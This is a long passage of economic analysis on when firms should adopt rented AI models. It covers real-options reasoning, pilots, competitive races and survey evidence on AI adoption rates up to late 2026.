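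A buyer that has sunk little of its own money still faces these risks. Suppliers that need to recover their costs may raise prices, and a firm that has redesigned its work around a model will accept a higher price before it switches. Competition limits these increases. Pereira and colleagues cite estimates that models whose weights anyone can download reach about 90% of the performance of proprietary ones at about a sixth of the price per token. For routine work, a supplier can't charge much more than the price of such a model plus the customer's switching cost. Firms doing advanced work have less protection, because more of them depend on one model.

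Suppliers can also ration capacity instead of raising the price. Microsoft's *Choose and purchase the right Azure OpenAI Service provisioned reservation* states that reservations provide a discount but do not guarantee capacity, and advises customers to set up the service before buying a reservation. Firms that bought their own machines in earlier waves of automation did not face this risk once the machines were installed.

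If a supplier failed, the new owner of its data centres would treat their construction cost as sunk and keep them running as long as customers paid more than the cost of power and staff, so rented models might even become cheaper. The immediate problems for a firm using the supplier would be the interruption and the chance that the new owner withdrew the model the firm had built its work around. A firm that already runs part of its work on a second supplier's model could move the rest within a short time. This works best when only one supplier fails, because the remaining suppliers might not have enough capacity if thousands of firms had to move in the same week.

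## Waiting for better models, running pilots and facing rivals

A firm that pays by the token can still regret starting too soon, because a much better model may appear a few months later and the firm cannot recover what it spent setting up the old one. It can also regret waiting too long, if it has learned nothing in the meantime or a rival has taken its customers.

### When a better model is coming

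Suppose a firm can spend 20 to set up a system that summarises its contracts. With today's model, the system would bring in 5 a year after token costs. The firm knows that a better model will arrive in a year and bring in 8 a year. The system's life, the timing of payments and the 10% interest rate are the same as in the invoice example.

| Plan | Gain in today's money |
|---|---|
| Start now and keep today's model | 35 |
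| Start now, then pay the full set-up cost again for the better model | 46.8 |
| Wait a year and start with the better model | 61.8 |
| Start now, then move to the better model for free | 65 |

The firm should wait if moving to the new model next year would cost more than 3.5, which is less than a fifth of the original set-up cost. By waiting, the firm loses the first year's 5 but saves 1.8 in interest on the set-up cost, so starting now is worth only 3.2 more, before the cost of moving. The firm can have good reason to wait even though nothing in the example is uncertain and it can stop paying for tokens at any time.

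Grenadier and Weiss (1997), in *Investment in technological innovations*, modelled this problem for a firm that faces a sequence of innovations whose timing and value it cannot predict. Older versions stay on sale, perhaps at a lower price, and a firm that adopts one version gets better at using the next. The firm can buy every version, buy the current one and keep it, skip the current one and buy the next, or wait to buy the current one until its successor appears. The first three options correspond to plans in the table. The last would suit a firm whose task today's models already do well, since it needs only a lower price. But AI suppliers retire old models, so this option may not be available for long.

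Learning can make it worth starting early even if the firm has to throw the first system away. In the example, a firm that starts now and rebuilds next year gains 15 less than one that waits. The two plans would be equally good if a year's experience let the firm earn an extra 1.5 a year from the better model, which is a lot to expect when that model brings in only 8 a year.

Progress is harder to plan for when a firm does not know how fast it will come. Farzin, Huisman and Kort (1998), in *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption*, found that a firm unsure when better versions will arrive, and how much better they will be, should adopt more slowly than a simple comparison of expected payoffs with the cost would suggest. They also concluded that a firm able to switch several times, such as one that can change AI models, needs this extra caution only for its last switch. But Hoppe (2002), in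 *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey of this research, reports that Ulrich Doraszelski later showed that the caution applies to earlier switches too, because each switch uses up one of a limited number of chances.

Doraszelski also distinguished the arrival of a new technology from its later improvement, and argued that firms may wait to adopt a technology until it is advanced enough. This may explain why American steelmakers were slow to adopt the basic oxygen furnace, a faster way of making steel. Engineers developed it in 1949, but no major American producer adopted it until 1964. It accounted for 12% of American steel capacity in 1968 and 80% in 1980. Steelmakers with working furnaces also had the same reason to delay as factories that kept their steam engines, so waiting for improvements is only part of the explanation.

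Allen Weiss, whose work Hoppe also describes, tested the effect of expected progress more directly by studying printed circuit board manufacturers that were deciding whether to adopt a new way of attaching components. Uncertainty about technological progress discouraged them from adopting the version on sale. Manufacturers with more skills and knowledge also tended to adopt later, which fits a theory that firms good at gathering information gain more by waiting to learn more. The firms best able to judge AI may therefore not be the first to deploy it fully.

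### What a pilot is worth

In the invoice example, the firm learns the system's value after a year whatever it does. Suppose instead that it can learn this only by running a pilot, a limited trial. Buying the system untested gains 21 on average. Deciding after a year's trial gains 34.5 before the cost of the trial, so the firm should pay up to 13.5 for the trial. With usage pricing, the firm can run the trial by using the system itself on a small share of the invoices.

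A pilot can also make a firm better at using AI, because its staff learn which records the system needs, how to check its work and which cases to leave to people. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, built a model around this benefit. A firm first chooses whether to deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. In the next period it sees how much AI models have improved and can then deploy fully if it has not already done so.

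| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Tewari's example |
|---|---|---|
| c | The firm's ability to use AI | 0.8 |
| m | Quality of today's models | 1 |
| M | Quality of the next period's models | Unknown, average 1.8 in the main case |
| I | Set-up cost of full deployment | 2 |
| p | Cost of a pilot | 0.12 |
| d | Ability gained by deploying | 0.2 |
| ℓ | Ability gained from a pilot | 0.4 |
| ρ | Share of the models' improvement that a deployed system captures | 0.2 to 0.9 |
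| δ | Value today of 1 received next period | 0.95 |

In each period that the firm uses AI, it earns its ability multiplied by the quality of the models. The share ρ is high if the firm can put a new model into its system easily, and low if it would have to rebuild the system to benefit. With E standing for the average over all possible outcomes, the three choices are worth

Deploy = cm − I + δ(c + d)[m + ρ(E[M] − m)]

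Wait = δE[max(cM − I, 0)]

Pilot = −p + δE[max((c + ℓ)M − I, 0)]

A firm that deploys earns 0.8 in the first period and pays 2, for a loss of 1.2. If its system captures 20% of an expected improvement of 0.8, the quality it can use rises from 1 to 1.16. The firm's ability has risen to 1, so it earns 1.16 on average in the second period, worth 1.102 today. The firm therefore loses 0.098 on average by deploying.

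A firm that waits will deploy only if M is above 2.5, because its ability is still 0.8 and it has to earn back 2. With the spread of outcomes that Tewari assumes, the chance of that is about 5%, so waiting is worth only 0.014. The pilot raises the firm's ability to 1.2, so it can deploy profitably if M is above 1.67, which has a 57% chance. The pilot is worth 0.117 after its cost.

| Expected quality next period | Share of progress captured | Deploy | Pilot | Wait | Best choice |
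|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 | Deploy |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Pilot |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Deploy |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Pilot |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Deploy |

At an expected quality of 1.8, the firm should deploy if its system captures at least 48% of the improvement, and at 2.4 the threshold rises to 73%. Faster progress makes AI more valuable but full deployment today harder to justify, which Tewari calls the AI waiting paradox. The gateways described earlier, which let a firm change models without rebuilding its systems, can raise the share of improvement it captures, but Tewari leaves out their cost.

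More uncertainty about M, with the same average, makes both the pilot and waiting more valuable, because the firm can decline to deploy if progress is disappointing. The value of deploying now depends only on the average, so it does not change. Uncertainty can therefore lead a firm to spend more on experiments while delaying full deployment.

Tewari's rule for when a pilot beats waiting is

p ≤ δE[max((c + ℓ)M − I, 0) − max(cM − I, 0)]

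The right-hand side is the average amount that the ability gained from the pilot adds to the value of the next period's decision. At an expected quality of 1.8 it is 0.223, so the firm should run the pilot if it costs 0.12 but not if it costs 0.25. A pilot that produces an impressive demonstration but teaches the firm nothing it can use later is worth close to nothing, because its ℓ is close to zero.

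Tewari chose the numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from real firms. The example depends heavily on the assumption that a firm learns twice as much from a small pilot as from full deployment. If it learned the same amount from both (ℓ = 0.2), the pilot would be worth −0.045 at an expected quality of 1.8, and a firm whose system captured 20% of progress should wait. A firm may well learn less from a pilot on a few clean invoices than from daily use with real ones.

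If the set-up cost were 1 instead of 2, the firm should deploy if its system captured at least 31% of the improvement, down from 48%, and waiting would be by far the worst choice. Lower set-up costs therefore weaken the reason to wait for better models but do not remove it. The paper's model also leaves out competitors and gives the firm only two periods to earn back its costs, which makes full deployment look less attractive. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software, and discloses that Omega may hold investments affected by the paper's themes.

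### A pilot needs a way to end

The management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal argued in 2004 that not every step-by-step project should be treated as an option. In Tewari's summary of their argument, a project is an option only if the firm has a credible right to go ahead, a limit on what it can lose, and a meaningful decision to make at the end. A trial with no rule for stopping lacks that decision, and often the limit on losses too.

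With the numbers in Tewari's example, the pilot is worth 0.117 if the firm can drop the project afterwards, but only 0.032 if it deploys whatever M turns out to be. The freedom to drop the project therefore accounts for nearly three-quarters of the pilot's value. If the firm repeats the pilot for a second period and learns nothing new, the present value of the total cost rises to 0.234, more than the 0.223 that the learning was worth.

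Firms can easily drift into either mistake with AI. When a trial disappoints, managers can try different instructions, another department or the next model, each at little cost. A factory owner who had ordered a machine had to decide whether to pay for it, but a firm with a small monthly token bill may never have to make such a decision. Tewari advises firms to settle in advance which results will lead to deployment and which will end the project. The invoice firm might agree to deploy the system if it codes 95% of invoices correctly over three months, and otherwise to stop.

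McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow rejected such narrow conditions in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*. They argued that option value exists wherever a firm has future choices and the potential to keep some of the resulting benefit for itself. The example partly supports them, because even a firm that always deploys after its pilot does slightly better than one that waits. But most of the pilot's value depends on the firm's willingness to stop. In the example it should drop about 43% of its pilots, so a high rate of abandoned pilots does not by itself show that firms chose badly.

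The condition of proprietary access is hard to meet with rented AI, since rivals can rent the same model. They cannot as easily copy what a firm learns about its own records and customers. By this test, a pilot has little option value if it shows only how good the model is, because competitors will soon know that too.

### Did firms that waited do better?

*AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that firms that adopt AI earlier are likely to take a larger share of the first gains because they learn and reach new markets sooner, though many of these gains later spread. Evidence from Chinese companies points the other way, at least in some industries. Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, followed more than 3,000 listed companies from 2016 to 2022 and scored each company's AI capability from its annual reports, AI-related assets and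 job advertisements.

They also scored how ready each company's technical fields were for AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, by counting how often patents in those fields also involved AI. Readiness can change quickly. Machine-tool parts, for example, moved from the second-lowest tenth of fields to the highest between 2016 and 2022. Zeng and colleagues cite drug discovery, where early users struggled because biological data were scattered or inaccessible, and later users did better once large databases existed.

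Companies in readier fields gained more from AI, mainly if they adopted it late. Zeng and colleagues classed companies that recruited AI staff in 2016 or 2017 as early adopters and the rest as late adopters. Readiness raised the return on AI capability, measured by the next year's revenue per employee, more than eight times as much for late adopters as for early ones. The effect for early adopters was too small to distinguish from zero.

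However, the estimates imply that late adopters came out ahead only where readiness was above about 0.75, and the average company scored 0.48. At that average, the estimates for early and late adopters are both slightly negative and almost the same. In fields with low readiness, more AI capability went with lower revenue per employee. The study therefore supports waiting until a field is ready more than waiting in general.

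The comparison is also rough, because the late group includes companies that may have hired no AI specialists, and companies chose when to start, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Most of the period came before firms could rent capable language models, and hiring specialists to build AI is a much larger commitment than paying by the token. Zeng and colleagues found that the gains came from progress in a company's existing fields, not from companies moving into fields that suited AI better. Companies that rent general-purpose models also depend on progress outside their control.

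*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that companies with deeper AI adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee between 2016 and 2025. The gains may not have arrived yet. Outside the technology sector, companies with less productive staff may also find AI more attractive, which would hide any benefit.

Studies can exaggerate the advantage of being first to sell a new product by leaving out companies that failed. Hoppe describes older work by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis on 50 markets, which included the failed pioneers that earlier studies had left out. It found that almost half of the pioneers failed and that late entrants were more successful on average. Selling a new product is different from using a new tool, but reports of early success with AI can leave out failures in the same way.

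### Racing a rival

All of these reasons to wait assume that the opportunity will still be there. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* describes two simple ways to include competitors. One treats their expected arrival as a steady loss from waiting, and the other as the risk of a sudden drop in profit. Both make a firm invest earlier. McDonald and Siegel's 10% yearly chance of losing the whole opportunity is an example of the second, and it cut the adoption threshold from 200 to 146. But neither explains when a rival will move, which depends partly on what the rival expects the firm to do.

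Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole worked out this problem in 1985, building on a model by Jennifer Reinganum. Hoppe's survey describes both models. The following example illustrates them with invented numbers. Two identical firms can each adopt a technology that lowers their costs. Adoption costs 200 today, and this price falls steadily by about 10% a year. The interest rate is 10%.

| Who has adopted | The firm's yearly profit |
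|---|---|
| Neither firm | 10 |
| This firm only | 22 |
| The rival only | 6 |
| Both firms | 12 |

In Reinganum's model, each firm must commit at the start to an adoption date. One firm adopts after 12 years, when the cost has fallen to 60, and the other after 19 years, when it has fallen to 30. In today's money, the first firm's profits are 103 after the cost of adoption and the second's are 92.5.

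Fudenberg and Tirole dropped the assumption that firms commit to their adoption dates in advance. If a firm expects its rival to adopt after 12 years, it does better to adopt slightly earlier and earn the 22 a year itself. The rival can reason in the same way and move earlier still. The first adoption date keeps getting earlier until going first is worth no more than going second. In the example, this date is 4.3 years from the start, when adopting still costs 130. Each firm ends up with 78.5, compared with 100 if neither had ever adopted.

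Competition has shortened the wait by nearly eight years and left both firms worse off, although their customers may have benefited from lower prices. It also magnifies the effect of a lower set-up cost. If adopting cost 160 today instead of 200, a cut of a fifth, the first firm would adopt after 2.1 years, about half its previous wait.

The race depends on the leader having time to profit from its lead. In the example, the second firm adopts almost fifteen years after the first. If it could copy the first at once, neither firm would earn 22 a year, and neither would have a reason to hurry. A rival that rents the same language model may be able to follow within months, so the fear of being overtaken should be strongest where an early lead lasts, for instance because customers rarely change supplier.

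Hoppe extended the model to a technology that may fail, where the first firm to adopt also shows the other whether it works. The leader risks paying the full cost for nothing, while the follower pays only if the leader succeeds. If success is likely, the firms still race to adopt first. If it is unlikely enough, each would prefer the other to go first, and the race becomes a waiting game. A small fall in the chance of success can therefore switch the firms from racing to waiting. Both may then earn more, despite the lower chance of success, because they no longer waste money trying to be first.

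Evidence of racing is mixed. David Genesove studied American newspapers that were deciding in the 1960s whether to buy offset presses, a newer printing technology. Where one of two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt than newspapers elsewhere, as the theory predicts. But a study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found that a firm's size and expectations affected when it adopted, with little sign that the number or order of earlier adopters did. Hoppe's survey covers both studies, and few others had tested these models directly when it appeared.

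### More competitors, less reward for waiting

With many competitors, each firm has less to gain from holding back. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, found that competition "drastically erodes" the value of the option to wait, so that firms invest when a project is worth barely more than it costs. Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, restates Grenadier's result for two firms in a form that extends easily to any number. Suppose n equal firms sell the same product and can add capacity at any time but never remove it. They invest when the yearly earnings from a unit of capacity reach

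P* = P_c / (1 − 1/(nε))

P_c is the level at which firms would invest if there were very many of them. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%.

The table uses an elasticity of 1.5 and the main example from McDonald and Siegel's model. In that example, a unit costs 100, the discount rate is 4%, and earnings have a volatility of 20% and no drift, so P_c is 8 a year.

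| Number of firms | Yearly earnings at which firms invest | Value of a unit that costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 300 |
| 2 | 12 | 150 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 115 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 107 |
| Very many | 8 | 100 |

The second competitor reduces the option premium the most. By the tenth, the premium is down to 7% of the cost, and with very many firms it disappears.

Uncertainty still delays these firms. If earnings were certain, competing firms would invest as soon as a unit earned 4 a year, the interest on its cost. With a volatility of 20% they wait for 8, however many of them there are. Rivals add capacity whenever earnings would otherwise rise above 8, which keeps them from going higher. The upside that a firm had to ignore in Maoz's argument therefore never comes, and a unit that earns 8 is worth only its cost of 100, so firms make no profit from waiting. The rest of the difference between the rows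 arises because firms with a large market share hold back capacity to protect their prices.

Grenadier's result assumes that each firm plans all its investment at the start and does not react if a rival invests more than expected. Novy-Marx reports an objection by Kerry Back and Dirk Paulsen that firms could not be trusted to follow such a plan, since it may require them to keep investing at a loss. When firms can react, the number of competitors no longer determines the outcome.

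Steg (2024), in *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, shows that two firms following simple strategies fall into a "preemption trap", in which they compete away all the profit, as a very large number of firms would. If each firm instead responds to its rival's extra investment by investing more itself, neither gains by rushing, and both keep some of the value of waiting. Novy-Marx finds that two firms that react to each other can also reach exactly the outcome given by Grenadier's formula, or even share monopoly profits, though sharing monopoly profits requires each to see and respond to the other's moves instantly. In the example, a unit owned by one of two firms could therefore be worth anything from 100 to 300 when they invest.

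These models describe firms adding capacity to sell identical products, so they fit some users of AI better than others. Translation agencies that rent the same AI models and sell similar work are close to the bottom of the table. Each has to pay its own set-up cost, but any saving soon reaches customers as lower prices. A manufacturer that uses AI to plan the maintenance of its own unusual machines may have no competitor for that saving, and can wait longer.

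### Copying other firms

Firms may also adopt AI because others have. Ameye, Bughin and van Zeebroeck (2023) found significant "epidemic effects" in AI use, meaning that AI spreads from firm to firm somewhat like an infection. Firms that did not know what to use AI for were less inclined to imitate others, but uncertainty about the returns from a known use still favoured imitation.

The difference makes sense, because a firm can copy a rival's chatbot without knowing whether it will be profitable, but not without seeing a use for AI in its own work. The difference also suggests that uncertainty about returns, which gives a firm without rivals a reason to wait, may lead a firm to adopt sooner once its competitors start adopting.

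Imitation of this kind could come from fear of falling behind, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's race, or from learning, as in Hoppe's waiting game, where a firm moves once another has shown that the technology works. Waiting for a rival's results helps a firm avoid some expensive mistakes, but copying the rival's decision before any results exist does not. If ten firms copy a decision this early, their adoption looks like strong evidence that AI is profitable, even though none of them yet knows whether it is.

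## How fast firms have adopted, expanded and cut back

The spread of AI can help show whether renting it has removed the old reasons to wait. If it has, many firms should have tried AI soon after capable models went on sale. If set-up costs still hold firms back, most firms that tried it should have stopped at uses that need little reorganisation. The spread of AI does not by itself show that AI is profitable, because firms copy one another.

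### How many firms use AI

The main official US measure of firms' AI use is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million employers into six groups and surveys one group every two weeks, so each firm answers every twelve weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the official figures, puts the share of firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks at 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 25.0% on 1 November 2026.

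Older figures from the same survey are much lower, mainly because the Bureau asked a narrower question, so combining them with the newer figures would overstate the growth in adoption. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) traces the changes in wording. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and in September 2025 about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes. It then asked about use in any business function, and by February 2026 about 30% of firms that size said yes.

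Other surveys give far higher rates. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of the firms used AI. The share in the United States was 78%, compared with a Census figure of about 17% at the time.

Firm size explains part of this gap. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found that the Census rate of 18% for the winter of 2025–26 rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how the question was asked. Yotzov and colleagues showed executives a list of technologies, including machine learning, image creation and robotics, and counted any firm that used at least one. A list reminds people of technologies they would not otherwise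 think of as AI. Both surveys may also miss firms with little interest in the subject, since only about 10% of the firms in the Census sample replied.

Some commercial counts are higher still. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figures with those of the consultancy McKinsey and of Ramp, which sells payment cards and expense software to businesses. Ramp counts a firm as an adopter if it paid for any AI product during the month. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) describes Ramp's result as adoption by more than half of all businesses, but Ramp's customers may be keener on new software than most firms.

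| Source | Firms covered | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US employers of all sizes | Any use in the past two weeks | 25.0% (November 2026) |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | Current use of a technology on a list | 69% (winter 2025–26) |
| Ramp | US firms in Ramp's payment records | A payment for AI that month | 55.9% (September 2026) |
| McKinsey | Organisations of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% (mid-2026) |

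None of these measures distinguishes a firm that has rebuilt its billing around an AI model from one where a manager sometimes asks a chatbot to improve a letter. They measure what share of firms have tried AI, and on all of them that share has risen quickly. Yotzov and colleagues asked British firms the same questions twice, less than a year apart, and the share using AI rose from 61% to 71%.

### Large firms are still ahead

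Large firms use AI more than small ones in every country with good figures, even though renting should help small firms most. In the United States, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows that use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with 20 or more employees, and did not change significantly among smaller ones. Willison's averages of six surveys describe AI use in early October 2026.

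| Employees | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

British figures look similar. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports adoption rates that rise from 24% of firms with fewer than ten employees to 44% of those with at least 250. In Europe more widely, *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that adoption rose on average between 2021 and 2025, but small and medium-sized firms lagged in every country studied.

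A fixed set-up cost would produce this gap between large and small firms, but the definition of adoption would produce some of it even without such a cost. A firm counts as a user if any part of it uses AI. If each department has an independent 5% chance of using AI, whatever the size of its firm, then a firm with one department has a 5% chance of counting as a user, and a firm with ten has about a 40% chance.

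The smallest firms are also slightly ahead of those with five to nineteen employees in adoption, although a fixed cost should hurt them most. An owner who works alone can start using a model without training anybody or agreeing on a new procedure. A firm with fifteen employees may need to do both, and seldom has a technical department to do the work.

Coyle and colleagues tested more directly whether organisation matters, using a British dataset that records both management practices and technology. Good management practices correlated more strongly with AI adoption than with adoption of other technologies. Firms that set targets well or let lower levels of the organisation develop products were more likely to use AI. Falling prices will not give a firm these abilities. The comparison cannot show that good management causes adoption, since well-run firms may also have more money to spend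 or more to gain.

### Most use is shallow

Bonney and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on what firms do with AI. They added questions to the Census survey between November 2025 and early 2026 and received about 117,000 responses. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of users), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Production, distribution and purchasing were among the least common. Since 18% of all firms used AI, these figures imply that only about 8% of American firms used it in four or more functions.

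Workers mostly used generative AI for writing or editing, searching for information and analysing documents. In 65% of cases they used it for no more than three kinds of task. Two-thirds of firms that used AI did so only to help with existing tasks, without handing any task over to it or creating new ones. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number.

A firm can use a model to draft an advertisement or summarise a contract without changing anyone else's work. In production and distribution, a model has to exchange information with stock records, suppliers and machines, and firms have mostly not adopted models there. Language models are also better at text than at moving goods, so set-up costs cannot fully explain the difference.

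Differences between similar workers help to show whether generative AI goes unused because it is unsuited to the work or for other reasons. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of American workers which tasks they did with generative AI. Workers used it in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half did. If the models were unsuited to a task, hardly anyone doing it would use them. Where only some workers in an occupation use them, the reason is more likely to be training, habit, permission or how the employer organises the work.

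Workers sometimes start using AI on their own. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that employees used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms said they used it in a business function. This kind of use has almost no sunk cost, so a firm can have plenty of it without having decided to adopt AI or having had an investment to postpone.

Executives make little use of AI themselves. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 28% did not use it in a typical working week, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for more than five hours. The average was 1.5 hours. American employees in a separate survey reported about 1.8 hours.

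The reported effects were small too. Of the executives, 89% said AI had not changed their firm's sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90% saw no effect on employment. Yotzov and colleagues assigned a number to each answer (2.5% for a small gain and 7.5% for a large one, for example) and estimated an average productivity gain of 0.29%. That is an average of about 2.6% among the firms that reported a change.

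The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, almost five times the gain so far, but they expected the share of firms using AI to rise only from 69% to 75%. They evidently expected firms that already used AI to do more with it. Their past predictions of their firms' sales and employment have closely matched later results, but they have had much less practice at predicting the effects of a new technology.

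Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives and found that most firms had adopted AI only shallowly, mainly by buying subscriptions. The median firm had 118 employees and expected to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026. The average was $8.3 million because a few very large companies expected to invest far more. The median budget is about a fifth of the engineering cost of the bare-bones vision system in the bakery example, so it leaves the typical firm little room to build its own systems.

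These executives were more optimistic, putting the average productivity gain from AI at 1.8% in 2025 alone, compared with 0.29% over three years in the other survey. Baslandze and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their own data, which they call a productivity paradox and attribute to the delay before new capabilities produce revenue. An executive whose staff finish reports sooner may reasonably call that a productivity gain, even if the firm has not yet sold more.

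They also found that the typical firm was adding little capital, unlike firms in earlier waves of technology. Renting AI should have this effect, so a firm's capital spending is a poor measure of how much it has committed to AI.

*AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports from conversations with executives that companies are spending billions of dollars on AI tools for their workers, but that most have not worked out what to do next. The set-up cost may be holding them back, or they may equally be making a sensible pause before better models arrive, like the pilot in Tewari's model. Shallow use fits both explanations, but firms held back by set-up costs will expand their use when integration becomes cheaper, while firms waiting for better models will do so when those arrive.

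### Faster than motors and robots, by one measure

ChatGPT became publicly available in late 2022, and by late 2026 a quarter of American employers used AI. Industrial robots had reached only 31% of Danish manufacturers almost thirty years after they became available. Cloud computing is a closer comparison because firms rent it, as they do AI. Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, and the study described earlier, of British firms between 2008 and 2015, found that 24% of the older firms and 17% of the younger ones used cloud services. Firms therefore seem to have tried AI at least as quickly as they tried the cloud, and much more quickly than they bought robots.

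Differences in how adoption is defined make AI use look more widespread relative to robots and cloud services. A manufacturer had to install a robot to count as an adopter, and a British firm had to buy a cloud service. An American firm counts as an AI user if someone there used a model in the past two weeks, possibly for free.

Adoption looks different when measured by depth of use. Historians measure the spread of electric motors by their share of the capacity for driving machinery, which rose from below 5% in 1899 to 25% in 1909. The nearest equivalent for AI would be its share of working time. The executives' 1.5 hours is about 4% of a forty-hour week, so by this rough measure firms in early 2026 were about where factories were in 1899. Hours probably understate what AI does, because a programming agent can work for a long time after a minute of instruction.

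AI use may also have grown quickly since then. The average time British executives spent using AI rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year.

### Plans, share prices and investment

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, so their plans can be compared with what happened. If set-up problems regularly delayed first use, fewer firms would keep using AI than had expected to. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that made this comparison. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. The shortfall had gone by the end of 2025, when slightly more than 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months and just over 21% did. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match for the first half of 2025, when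 about 9% of firms had planned to use it.

Firms that want to start using AI now seem to do so on time. Only the totals for planned and actual adoption match, though, so some firms may have dropped their plans while others started without any. The working paper also found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match later results in their industries. These firms could predict their use of AI much better than its results, and an option to stop is worth most in that situation.

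*Market Feedback about Emerging Technologies*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, finds that after companies announced investments in AI or green technology, they adjusted those investments in line with the share price reaction. They did so more for these technologies than for other investments, especially when they faced more uncertainty and when investors knew the field well.

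Another possible explanation is that managers learned nothing from the share price, and that the price and the later investment both reflected the same underlying prospects. The researchers tested this and concluded that managers were more likely to be learning from the market. This supports the part of the theory in which firms commit gradually and revise their plans as news arrives. It is weaker evidence for irreversibility. In Bernanke's urn, one more marble changes the estimate most when the urn holds few marbles, so an uncertain firm would respond more to investors even if it could undo the investment for free.

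*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) found that capital spending grew faster at firms more exposed to AI, the opposite of what one might expect if uncertainty about AI were making firms wait. It measures exposure with an "AI beta", which is how strongly a company's share price moves with a factor linked to AI. The study fixed each company's beta in late September 2025, then compared its capital spending over the next three reported quarters with an earlier period of the same length. Capital spending grew by roughly 9 to 11 percentage points more for each additional unit of beta, and the estimates hardly changed after adjusting for other differences between companies. Research and development spending also appeared to grow faster at first, but the difference shrank to about 0.6 points after the same adjustment and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

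Much of this result has a simpler explanation than uncertain firms choosing to invest instead of wait. The share prices of companies that build data centres and make chips move strongly with AI, and these suppliers, who took on the sunk cost, were increasing their capital spending fast over the same period. A firm that uses their models by the token records no capital spending, so whether it adopts eagerly or hesitates doesn't affect the estimate. A high beta also measures how much a company stands to gain or lose from AI, not how unsure it is. A better test would follow firms that rent AI, measure their uncertainty before they start, and compare the date and size of their first serious deployment.

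### Few signs of retreat in the totals

Any retreat from AI by large American companies in 2025 was brief. A September 2025 chart of Census figures by the investment firm Apollo showed the share using AI falling from a peak of about 14% in July to around 12%. Some of these companies may have tried AI and stopped, as low exit costs would allow. But by October 2026 the rate for large companies, measured with a broader survey question, had risen by about ten percentage points in eight months.

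The biweekly figures also fall sometimes, as when the national rate dropped from 18.9% to 17.5% between late January and early February 2026. Such a drop does not mean that firms have stopped using AI, because consecutive surveys go to different groups of firms. Surveys twelve weeks apart go to the same group, although not all of the same firms reply each time. The table rearranges Kent Applied's figures to compare surveys of the same group.

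| Group first surveyed for the period ending | First survey | 12 weeks later | 24 weeks later | 36 weeks later | 48 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% | 17.5% | 19.5% | 21.8% | 24.2% |
| 30 November 2025 | 17.2% | 18.2% | 20.6% | 22.4% | 25.0% |
| 14 December 2025 | 17.8% | 18.9% | 20.6% | 23.2% | – |
| 28 December 2025 | 17.7% | 19.1% | 20.6% | 23.8% | – |
| 11 January 2026 | 18.2% | 19.8% | 21.7% | 23.8% | – |
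| 25 January 2026 | 18.9% | 19.8% | 21.5% | 24.6% | – |

*The grouping assumes that the Bureau kept the same six groups throughout the year.*

All twenty comparisons of a group with its own earlier rate show a rise. The early February dip disappears because that group had started from a low rate of 17.3%. An apparent fall in October 2026, from 24.6% to 24.2%, also disappears. The Bureau had begun asking about "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new name for AI, and the group that answered the new question had been at 21.8% twelve weeks earlier.

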